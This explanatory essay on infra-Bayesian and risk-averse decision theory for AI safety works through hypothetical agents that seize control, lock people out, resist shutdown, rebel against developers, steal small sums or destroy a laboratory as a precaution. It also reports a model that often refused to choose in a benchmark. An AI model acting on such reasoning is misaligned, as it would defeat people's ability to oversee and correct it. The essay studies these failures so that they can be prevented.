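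Tarsney's proofs assume an agent that maximises expected utility, but near-absolute power also attracts a maximin agent, and showing this requires no assumption about symmetry. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the agent's favourite outcome is worth 1, and that some position lets it bring about any outcome with probability at least 0.99 under every distribution in its credal set. That position then has a lower expectation of at least 0.99, whatever the agent's goal. If the agent's present situation guarantees it 0.5 and a failed attempt to reach that position is worth 0, the agent will make the attempt if the lowest probability of success in its credal set is above about 0.505.

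## How uneven uncertainty changes which actions are robustly good

The counting result for credal sets assumes that each option in the smaller set has counterparts in the larger set that are exactly as uncertain. Real options rarely match this closely. An agent may know what will happen if it stops but very little about what will happen if it carries on, or the reverse. Maximin penalises the more uncertain choice, which can change how many goals favour each choice. No published work seems to cover this case, so the figures in the next example are new calculations.

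### Three outcomes and one uncertain side

Suppose an agent can stop, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose between two others. As in the Pac-Man example, the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six versions of the utility function. A certain option always delivers its outcome. An uncertain option delivers its outcome with probability 1 − ε and otherwise may lead to any of the three, and the agent assigns no probabilities to which. The lower expectation of an uncertain option is

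(1 − ε) × (utility of its intended outcome) + ε × (lowest utility)

Since the lowest utility is 0, the uncertainty simply multiplies the option's value by 1 − ε. If only continuing is uncertain, the values are as follows:

| Utility of stopping | Value of stopping | Value of continuing, ε = 0.2 | Value of continuing, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

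Each row covers two of the six versions. In the middle row, stopping is worth 5 and continuing is worth 10 × (1 − ε), so continuing is better only if ε is below 0.5. The agent therefore continues in four of the six versions when ε is below 0.5 and in two when ε is between 0.5 and 1. At ε = 1, continuing is worth 0 in every version, so the agent never prefers it.

Above 0.5, the agent is no longer retargetable from stopping to continuing. Turner and Tadepalli's definition requires a single permutation that turns every version favouring stopping into one favouring continuing. No such permutation exists here, because four versions favour stopping, only two favour continuing, and a permutation never turns two different versions into the same one.

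The tendency is now towards stopping. In both versions that favour continuing, stopping has a utility of 0. Swapping that 0 with the utility of either other outcome makes the agent stop, and the two swaps produce all four versions that favour stopping. The agent is therefore twofold retargetable from continuing to stopping. The uncertainty has reduced the share of goals that lead to continuing, but until ε reaches 1, a designer can still make the agent continue by giving stopping a utility of 0.

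Now suppose that only stopping is uncertain. If stopping is the agent's favourite outcome, it is worth 10 × (1 − ε), while the best alternative is worth 5 for certain. When ε is above 0.5, the agent continues despite this preference, because it can't rely on stopping to deliver the outcome it wants.

| Uncertain side | Versions favouring continuing, ε below 0.5 | ε between 0.5 and 1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
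| Continuing only | 4 | 2 | 0, with 2 ties |
| Stopping only | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Both equally | 4 | 4 | 0, with 6 ties |

The threshold depends on how the middle utility compares with the others. In general, it is

ε = (highest − middle)/(highest − lowest)

An agent that values its favourite outcome far more than the runner-up will tolerate a lot of uncertainty to get it. With utilities of 10, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.9, so an agent that is uncertain only about continuing still continues in four versions at ε = 0.8. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the threshold is 0.1.

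If stopping and continuing are uncertain to different degrees, their relative uncertainty affects the agent's choice. Suppose ε is 0.4 for stopping and 0.6 for continuing. When stopping has a utility of 5, its value is 3 and the value of continuing is 4, so the agent still continues in four versions, even though ε for continuing is above 0.5.

With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, uncertainty alone would not have changed the count. A Bayesian that spread the probability ε evenly over the three outcomes would continue in four versions for every ε below 1, whichever side was uncertain, and so would an agent that planned for the best case. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the Bayesian's count also changes, but only once ε exceeds about 0.27, whereas maximin changes the count at a smaller ε.

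### Deference and control

Suppose that stopping means letting people shut the agent down, and continuing means keeping control. A maximin agent chooses the option with the higher worst-case expected utility, so the same decision rule can produce an agent that defers or one that resists. It defers if its hypotheses describe shutdown precisely but leave the results of its own actions open, and resists if they leave open what people will do once it has stopped.

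In most of the examples that motivate infra-Bayesianism, the uncertainty is about people. Appel and Kosoy's household robot, for instance, can model itself better than it can model the people around it. When such a robot hands a decision to people, the outcome depends more on what it can't predict.

Taking control can then raise the lower expectation. Suppose a robot's project is worth 1 if everything goes to plan. With probability 0.4 the result depends on people, who might do anything. A maximin robot assumes they will do the most harm they can and ignores any help they might give, so it values that case at 0 and the project has a lower expectation of 0.6. Locking people out of the workshop cuts the probability to 0.1 but reduces the project's value by 0.2 whatever happens. The lower expectation rises to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the robot locks the door. A Bayesian robot that expects a value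 of 0.5 when people intervene would leave the door open, because its expected value is 0.8 with the door open and 0.75 with it locked.

The result reverses if the outcome of trying to take control is also uncertain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people resist being locked out, after which anything may happen. Locking the door is now worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the robot leaves it open. A designer could encourage this with a precedent-based law, like the cleaning robot's, that allows any outcome after a new kind of attempt to take control.

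Tarsney shows that an expected-utility maximiser will take some risk to reach a more powerful position if, whatever its goal, that position lets it improve on every lottery it has now. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.6, the more powerful position is worth 0.9 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that knows the probability of failure makes the attempt if that probability is below one third.

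Planning for the worst case discourages a bid for power when the bid is the uncertain option, and encourages it when the status quo is uncertain. If the probability of failure could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the attempt has a lower expectation of 0.45, and a maximin agent stays where it is. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over that range expects 0.63 and makes the attempt. Now suppose the probability of failure is known to be 0.4, so the attempt is worth 0.54, and the present position is worth anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The maximin agent makes the attempt because staying guarantees only 0.4, while the Bayesian stays because it expects 0.6 from doing so.

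An agent can also raise its worst-case expected utility by learning. Tarsney argues that free information is useful for almost any goal, since an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. The same reasoning applies to an infra-Bayesian agent that compares whole policies, because ignoring the information is still one of its options. Watching people may therefore protect the agent with fewer resources than controlling them would, but only under laws that make people's past behaviour a guide to their future behaviour.

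### The debate about drastic precautions

Readers of Kosoy and Appel's introduction soon asked how far an agent would go to protect itself from a bad case. Donald Hobson imagined an agent that understands most of physics but not one fundamental particle. Someone processes data from an experiment on that particle on a badly secured computer. Because the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the particle, it has to allow for data that happen to take over the computer and turn it into a hostile superintelligence. Hobson expected the agent to do something extreme, such as blowing up the laboratory.

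Hobson accepted that a hypothesis has no effect on the agent's choice if it allows anything to happen whatever the agent does. The problem arises with hypotheses of intermediate width, which allow for an adversary but give the agent some chance of beating it. It can then seem worthwhile to spend a lot of resources fighting that imagined adversary.

Kosoy replied that an agent with a prior over laws does not start with complete Knightian uncertainty about everything. Suppose the prior includes a narrow law, under which the data are harmless, and a wide law, under which they might do anything. Leaving the laboratory alone is worth 1 under the narrow law and 0 under the wide law, while destroying it is worth 0.7 under both. The agent destroys the laboratory only if the wide law has a weight above 0.3.

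Kosoy added that updating can make the Knightian uncertainty grow as well as shrink. This matters for Hobson's case because an experiment on a poorly understood particle may well produce data that are unlikely under the narrow law. Suppose the wide law starts with a weight of 0.02, and the infra-Bayesian update multiplies its weight by 0.1 and the narrow law's weight by 0.001. The wide law then has about 0.67 of the total weight, and if the payoffs are unchanged, the agent destroys the laboratory. A prior over laws therefore protects the laboratory only while a narrow enough law keeps most of the weight.

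Another commenter used games to examine the problem. A law that only requires the board to show a legal chess position doesn't help the agent, because every move might be followed by checkmate. A law under which every change uses up some limited resource is more informative, but the agent could then improve its worst case by destroying the resource, leaving less for an adversary to use. The commenter imagined an agent that burns energy so that a hidden, hostile superintelligence can't use it.

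Appel answered that the adversary is only a way to picture the minimum in the formula, and that guarding against bad possibilities in a set is ordinary risk aversion. The agent also maximises its worst-case expected utility, which is different from giving up everything else to avoid the worst outcome. A law that puts a low upper limit on the probability of a danger, such as a stroke, also limits what the agent will give up to prevent it.

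For the energy example, Appel derived a condition under which the agent acts normally. Let *w*₁ be the weight of a normal law and *w*₀ the weight of a law under which the possible harm grows with the energy available. Acting normally is worth 1 under the normal law and 0 under the energy law. Burning energy is worth *x*₁ and *x*₀ respectively. The agent acts normally if

*w*₁ × (1 − *x*₁) ≥ *w*₀ × *x*₀

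The left side is the loss from burning energy when the world is normal, and the right side is the gain when it is dangerous, each multiplied by the weight of its law. Suppose burning energy is worth 0.3 under both laws and the energy law has a weight of 0.01. The loss is 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693 and the gain is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the agent acts normally. With these payoffs, it would start burning energy only if the normal law's weight fell below 0.3.

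A precaution that sacrifices little can pass the test. If it is worth 0.995 under the normal law and 0.6 under the energy law, the loss is 0.00495 and the gain is 0.006, so the agent takes it, which looks sensible. The commenter wondered whether the problem was Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous stake dominates a decision. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, the gain can never exceed *w*₀, so a law with a tiny weight can't justify a large sacrifice. Bounded utility protects a Bayesian in the same way.

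Appel's condition measures the loss from a precaution by the agent's own utility function, so it makes precautions proportionate only to the losses that function includes. A loss of 0.005 could represent the price of a better lock, or the destruction of a laboratory if the utility function assigns the laboratory almost no value.

Appel expected the best policy in practice to be conditional: act normally, and start burning energy only if things begin to go wrong. If there are no false alarms, this policy sacrifices nothing under the normal law and still gives some protection under the energy law. It fails when the danger is a trap that gives no warning, because the agent must then decide in advance. These replies show that maximin leads to drastic action only when the agent gives enough weight to a law under which a danger remains possible and has a precaution that does little harm by the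 agent's own standards.

### Research on risk-averse AI

Research on power-seeking has paid more attention to risk aversion than to Knightian uncertainty. A risk-averse agent may know all the probabilities and still prefer a smaller, safer reward to a gamble with a higher average payoff. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon based mostly on work by Carl Shulman, describes a hypothetical AI confined to a box. The AI estimates that trying to escape has an 80% chance of winning it the universe and a 20% chance of getting it shut down. If it were sufficiently risk-averse, it would instead cooperate and receive a reward.

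Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, turn this idea into a detailed proposal. They recommend training AIs to value extra resources less and less, and paying them to cooperate. Their preferred utility function is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay as promised. The AI cooperates for about 394 dollars. This sum already has a utility of 0.98, and even the whole universe can't be worth more than 1. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain of payment.

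In general, if *p* is the probability of payment and *q* the probability of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln(*p*/(*p* − *q*))

when success would bring practically unlimited wealth. No payment is enough unless *p* is greater than *q*.

This protection comes from the shape of the utility function, not from maximin. Suppose an agent values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Its lower expectation from rebelling is 30% of the universe, so a wage of a few hundred dollars won't persuade it to cooperate.

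Combining maximin with Thornley and MacAskill's utility function can help or hurt, depending again on which probability is uncertain. The agent then compares the lowest probability of payment with the lowest probability of success:

| Probability of successful rebellion | Probability of payment | Agent that uses the midpoints | Maximin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Rebels, whatever the payment | Cooperates for any payment |
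| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Cooperates for about 161 dollars | Rebels, whatever the payment |

Thornley and MacAskill give reasons to expect both kinds of uncertainty. An AI may suspect that any apparent opportunity to take over is a test, which lowers the worst-case value of rebelling. But developers control nearly all the information an AI sees, and AIs will probably receive many fake offers, which lowers the worst-case value of cooperating. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers build trust through public commitments and a long record of paying. For a maximin agent, such a record would help only if it raised the lowest probability of payment under the agent's hypotheses.

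A critic of the proposal raised a worry similar to Hobson's, arguing that a risk-averse AI is just one that badly wants to prevent certain outcomes, and that taking over may be the best way to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill reply with the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. Rebelling has a 50% chance of succeeding and preventing the catastrophe, which cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20%, but gives the AI a 51% chance of being paid and able to make 394 blue paperclips.

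The AI still prefers to cooperate, however many blue paperclips a takeover would bring. Under this utility function, adding 394 blue paperclips to a catastrophe restores about 98% of the lost utility. The AI therefore cares mainly about the risk of a catastrophe without payment, which is 10% if it rebels and 9.8% if it cooperates. The argument holds only if payment can still reach the AI and be useful to it during the catastrophe. An agent that applied maximin to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones would gain much less from a small payment, since 394 blue paperclips would offset only about a fifth of the damage.

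Thornley and MacAskill concede that drastic precautions remain a problem for some goals. A very risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. Payments reduce this danger within limits. If the AI is 90% confident that it could receive and spend its payment during a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe by a factor of up to about 10. It would need to be 99.9% confident to follow instructions that raise the risk by a factor of 1,000. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

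Too much risk aversion can also make an AI more willing to commit small crimes. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the risk-aversion coefficient α at 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With α at 1, the figures are 0.51 and 0.99, so it steals. Maximin creates a similar incentive whenever a small theft is more predictable than an honest reward.

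There is some evidence on whether training can produce such attitudes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then tested it on gambles with enormously higher stakes. According to Thornley and MacAskill, much of the caution carried over, though imperfectly. A model that answers cautiously about a hypothetical gamble might still behave differently when it has a real opportunity to take over.

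Without such training, most leading models now show little risk aversion. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. For OpenAI's full-size models, the sure amount as attractive as the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and the researchers count GPT-5.6 as risk-neutral. Many of the newest models treated realistic scenarios as purely numerical bets and mostly ignored details such as legal constraints.

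Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. More capable models therefore do not necessarily become risk-neutral. But Opus 5 was also less consistent than its rivals. Its sure amount shifted by up to about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices appeared together or one at a time.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a risk-tolerant AI might evade oversight if the potential gain were large enough, but they have not yet tested whether choices between gambles predict such behaviour. Their bets also had known, even odds, so they did not measure attitudes to Knightian uncertainty, which would require bets like Ellsberg's.

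## Whether a worst-case guarantee helps when the goal is wrong

Maximin and risk aversion both affect how an agent pursues its utility function, but neither corrects a utility function that leaves out something people value. Let *u* be the agent's utility function and *v* be what people value. Suppose an agent schedules appointments for a hospital. Its *u* depends only on how soon patients see a doctor, while *v* also depends on whether their treatment works. Policy x gives every patient two minutes, which keeps waiting times short but cures nobody. Policy y allows longer appointments.

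| Policy | Lowest expected *u* | Lowest expected *v* | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A maximin agent chooses x because its worst-case expected value of *u* is 0.8, which is more than 0.6. If the agent's law is true, the expected value of *u* will be at least 0.8, but *v* may be 0. Adding more environments to the credal set does not address this mistake, because the agent still scores every environment by *u*. A Bayesian agent that maximised *u* would also ignore *v*.

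A floor under *u* gives a floor under *v* only if *u* never overstates *v* by much. Let δ be the largest amount by which *u* exceeds *v* in any history. Then, for every distribution *P*,

E_*P*[*v*] ≥ E_*P*[*u*] − δ

If δ is 0.1, a guarantee of at least 0.8 for *u* implies at least 0.7 for *v*. But if *u* is 1 and *v* is 0 in even one history, δ is 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing. Even if such histories are rare in tests, the agent may find a policy that makes them common, and it will prefer that policy if it scores well on *u*.

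### Taking the worst case over goals

A designer could instead give the agent a set *G* of candidate utility functions and have it plan for the worst of those too:

value of policy π = minimum, over all *g* in *G* and all *P* in Λ(π), of E_*P*[*g*]

If *G* contains *u* and *v*, the worst-case value of x is 0 and that of y is 0.6, so the agent chooses y, but only because the designer included *v*. If *v* had ignored whether treatment works, as *u* does, the agent could still have chosen x.

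The designer does not have to write down *v* exactly, because a floor under every function in *G* is also a floor under every weighted average of them. If the designer knows that people value short waits and effective treatment, but not in what proportion, *G* needs only one function for each. The guarantee still does not protect anything that none of these functions rewards, such as patients' privacy.

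The functions also need a common scale. Suppose one policy is worth 0.5 under *u* and 0.7 under *v*, while another is worth 0.6 and 0.4. The agent prefers the first, whose minimum is 0.5. Doubling every value of *v* doesn't change the preferences *v* represents, but the minimums become 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent now prefers the second.

A broad set of goals is safer in one respect, because it is more likely to include *v*, but each extra candidate can make maximin reject a useful policy. Suppose the designer adds a mistaken candidate *w*, under which long appointments are almost worthless. Policy *z* keeps the hospital's old schedule.

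| Policy | *u* | *v* | *w* | Lowest of *u* and *v* | Lowest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| z | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With *w* in the set, the agent chooses z and improves nothing. Weighting the goals, as an infra-Bayesian agent weights its laws, would reduce the influence of *w*. If *w* has a weight of 0.05 and *u* and *v* share the rest equally, y is worth 0.575, x 0.425 and z 0.2. But *v* then needs enough weight. With only *u* and *v* in the set, the agent chooses y only if *v* has a weight above 0.25.

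In the extreme case, *G* contains every way of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes. Each outcome has a worst case of 0, while an even lottery over all three is worth 5 under every assignment, so the agent prefers the lottery. Permuting the utilities leaves *G* unchanged, so the agent is no longer retargetable, but it is also useless. To narrow *G* without excluding *v*, the designer or the agent needs evidence about what people want.

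### Goals defined over computations

Kosoy's programme aims to have the agent infer the right goal. One obstacle is that reinforcement learning usually defines utility over the agent's own observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that an agent may care about things it never observes, such as how many people have malaria. If its utility depended only on reports of malaria, false reports would satisfy it as well as true ones. Different agents also have different observations, so defining utility this way provides no common terms for saying that an AI and a person have the same goal.

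Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel presented in November 2021, defines goals over computations instead. Each hypothesis describes the physical universe, the outputs of programs, and how the two are related. The agent's utility depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Because the theory treats a person's mind as a program, the agent can care about a person it never sees. This commits the agent to computationalism, a controversial philosophical view on which a perfect simulation of something matters as much as the thing itself.

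In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a second interview on Filan's podcast, Kosoy explained how the theory determines whether a program is running. One compares what the physical universe would look like if the program output 0 with what it would look like if the program output 1. The universe must be running the program if the two cases have no physical outcome in common, but there is no evidence that it is if the cases are the same.

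Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The two distributions share a probability of 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". This overlap of 0.4 is the highest possible probability that the program is not running, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6. Kosoy and Appel call the general form of this calculation the bridge transform.

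The calculation requires Knightian uncertainty about what programs output, so hypotheses must be sets of distributions. An agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no alternative to compare with, and if every hypothesis were a single distribution, the bridge transform would imply that nearly every program is always running. The agent locates itself in the universe by the same method. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the universe would look different depending on how the agent's source code responded to seeing one.

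### Inferring what people want

The theory also needs a way to tell which programs are agents. Kosoy and Appel measure a program's intelligence, relative to a utility function, by comparing it with policies drawn at random:

intelligence = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well)

If one random policy in 1,000 does as well, the program scores about 10. A high score suggests that the program is an agent with that utility function.

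However, every program scores highly on a utility function that rewards doing exactly what the program does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued on such grounds that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent wants, but Kosoy disagrees. One possible remedy is to subtract the length of the utility function's description from the score. Suppose a program makes 400 yes-or-no choices while doing a task, and one random policy in a million does the task as well. The program scores about 20 on a utility function that rewards doing the task and 400 on one that rewards making exactly those choices. If describing the task takes 12 bits and listing the choices takes 400, the adjusted scores are about 8 and 0.

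Kosoy's proposal for using these tools was originally called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. By 2023 Kosoy had renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would take three steps:

1. Find its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Its programmers are an example.
2. Classify the precursors, and discard the hypothesis if any of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
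3. Combine the utility functions of the human precursors and act on the result.

The second step defends against manipulation through the hypothesis that hostile beings are simulating the agent. An ordinary agent's hypothesis has to include both the laws of physics and a complicated rule for translating them into observations, such as the pixels of its camera. The simulation hypothesis might need a simpler rule. Kosoy told Filan that this could make its description 100 bits shorter, and so make it 2^100 times as likely under a prior that favours simplicity. The hypothesis could then predict a catastrophe unless the agent handed over control. Physicalism removes the need for a translation rule, and PreDCA also discards hypotheses in which such beings created the AI.

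Looking for precursors also gives the AI no reason to change people's wishes to make them easier to satisfy, because its goal comes from the people who existed before it and changing their wishes afterwards does not change that goal. To help its user in particular, the AI could pick the precursor whose observations depend most closely on the AI's actions.

This plan has gaps. If it is certain under a hypothesis that a programmer built the AI, supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, so the test cannot identify the programmer as a precursor. Kosoy suggests also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's choice open. Kosoy also has no concrete plan for the classifier, which would require knowledge from outside computer science.

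Choosing among goals is also a problem here. Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and suggests resolving this arbitrarily or perhaps by a risk-averse method. One risk-averse method would be to take the worst case over every function that fits, but this would have the same problems of scale and breadth as in the hospital example. Kosoy also concedes that once the AI is confident about its precursors' goals, it will defer to people only as far as those goals require. If the AI has inferred the wrong goals, it will again have a guarantee for the wrong utility function, and people may be unable to correct it.

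### The monotonicity principle

The original version of physicalism also restricts which goals an agent can act on. Under the *monotonicity principle*, running an additional program can never make things worse, so the agent can't prefer that a program not run, even if the program is a person in agony. The destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

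The principle comes from combining the bridge transform with maximin. The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal further computations. If the agent wants a program not to run, the worst case is that the program is already running somewhere, and nothing the agent does can improve that case.

Matolcsi gives an example in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023). An agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. Suppose the torture is worth −10, however many identical copies of it exist, and the ice cream is worth 1. If the torture may already be happening somewhere unseen, refusing has a worst case of −10 and accepting has a worst case of −9, so the agent accepts. It does not assume that the ice cream already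 exists too, because that would improve the outcome of refusing.

The result depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies. If every copy added another −10, the agent would refuse. But if the harm grew with the square root of that number, and a million copies might already exist, one more would add only about 0.005, so the agent would still accept. Physicalism requires that copies make no difference. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that nobody can say whether a computer that calculates every byte twice is running one copy of a program or two.

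This is a serious problem for PreDCA, because many people prefer that certain kinds of suffering not occur. Even if the AI inferred that preference correctly, it would act as though people did not have it. Planning for the worst case would then cause the AI to pursue the wrong goal.

### Replies to the objection

Matolcsi regards the principle as a weakness of infra-Bayesianism in general. Kosoy replied, correctly, that it follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. Suppose a law limits the probability that the torture is already happening to 0.01. Refusing then has a lower expectation of −0.1 and accepting still has −9, so the agent refuses. It would accept only if the limit were above 0.9. But physicalism leaves this uncertainty unlimited by design, because that gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent describes the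 universe in more detail. Kosoy conjectured that these properties are important for learning.

Kosoy and Appel have also suggested that only a perfect physicalist has to obey the principle, and that humans are not perfect physicalists. Even if this explains why people have preferences that violate the principle, an AI built to serve them would still need a way to represent those preferences. Another suggestion is that no agent can be certain that death is the end, so someone who prefers death to suffering may expect something better than the worst case.

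Kosoy has sometimes considered accepting the principle, reasoning that an AI would create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly opposes this reasoning. It also fails in the ice cream example, where the agent has to create the suffering to get the benefit.

One of Matolcsi's readers proposed assuming that the unknown parts of the world tend towards randomness rather than the worst possible state. This would stop the agent from imagining hidden torture everywhere. But the world can be worse than random, so the agent's estimate would no longer be a lower bound on its expected utility, and that bound is Kosoy's main reason for using maximin.

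The most developed reply, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025), changes the bridge transform to keep only the cases in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows, plus any others then needed for consistency. A hypothesis can now imply that a program is not running, so an agent can prefer that it not run. Ogren, who credits Kosoy with the mathematics, proves that the new transform always yields a consistent hypothesis about which programs run, and that it can produce every such hypothesis.

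A drawback of this change is that a more precise hypothesis can introduce a possibility the agent had already excluded, when it should only rule possibilities out. Suppose an agent has no idea how a program's output relates to the physical world. The new transform treats the two as unconnected, which implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to damage learning in some way, but nobody has shown whether it does.

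With the new transform, an agent can treat a detailed simulation of a suffering person as harmful, even inside its own reasoning. Ogren notes that this could also keep the agent from running computations it needs for learning, and suggests letting it ignore the harm on one trusted computer.

### What has been proved

The theorems cover the mathematics of hypotheses and mostly assume finite sets of programs and physical states. The claims needed to show that an AI would be safe are still conjectures or open problems.

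| Part of the programme | Status |
|---|---|
| The bridge transform bounds the probability that a program is running | Proved |
| The 2025 transform removes the monotonicity principle | Proved, with the loss of at least one useful property |
| A physicalist agent learns which universe it is in | No regret bound, and no suitable definition of regret |
| The intelligence measure recovers what people want | Conjecture |
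| An AI and its user reach compatible beliefs | Conjecture |
| PreDCA produces an aligned AI | Hypothesis that depends on the three rows above and on a classifier |

The conjecture about compatible beliefs might make the classifier unnecessary. If an AI and its user share a universe, see the same evidence and start from compatible priors, the AI should not conclude that hostile beings are simulating it unless the user has reason to believe this too. But Kosoy thinks the theorem may also require the two to have similar utility functions. The argument could then be circular, since PreDCA is supposed to give the AI the user's goal.

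Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in physicalism and says regret bounds are essential for proving an agent safe. In 2022 Kosoy offered only a sketch, in which an agent that can identify its universe by a harmless experiment does as well as if it had known its universe from the start. The regret bounds that Kosoy and colleagues have published since then do not cover physicalist agents. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index of posts, which runs to December 2025, lists a 2022 proposal to test the physicalist definition of an agent but no results from such a test.
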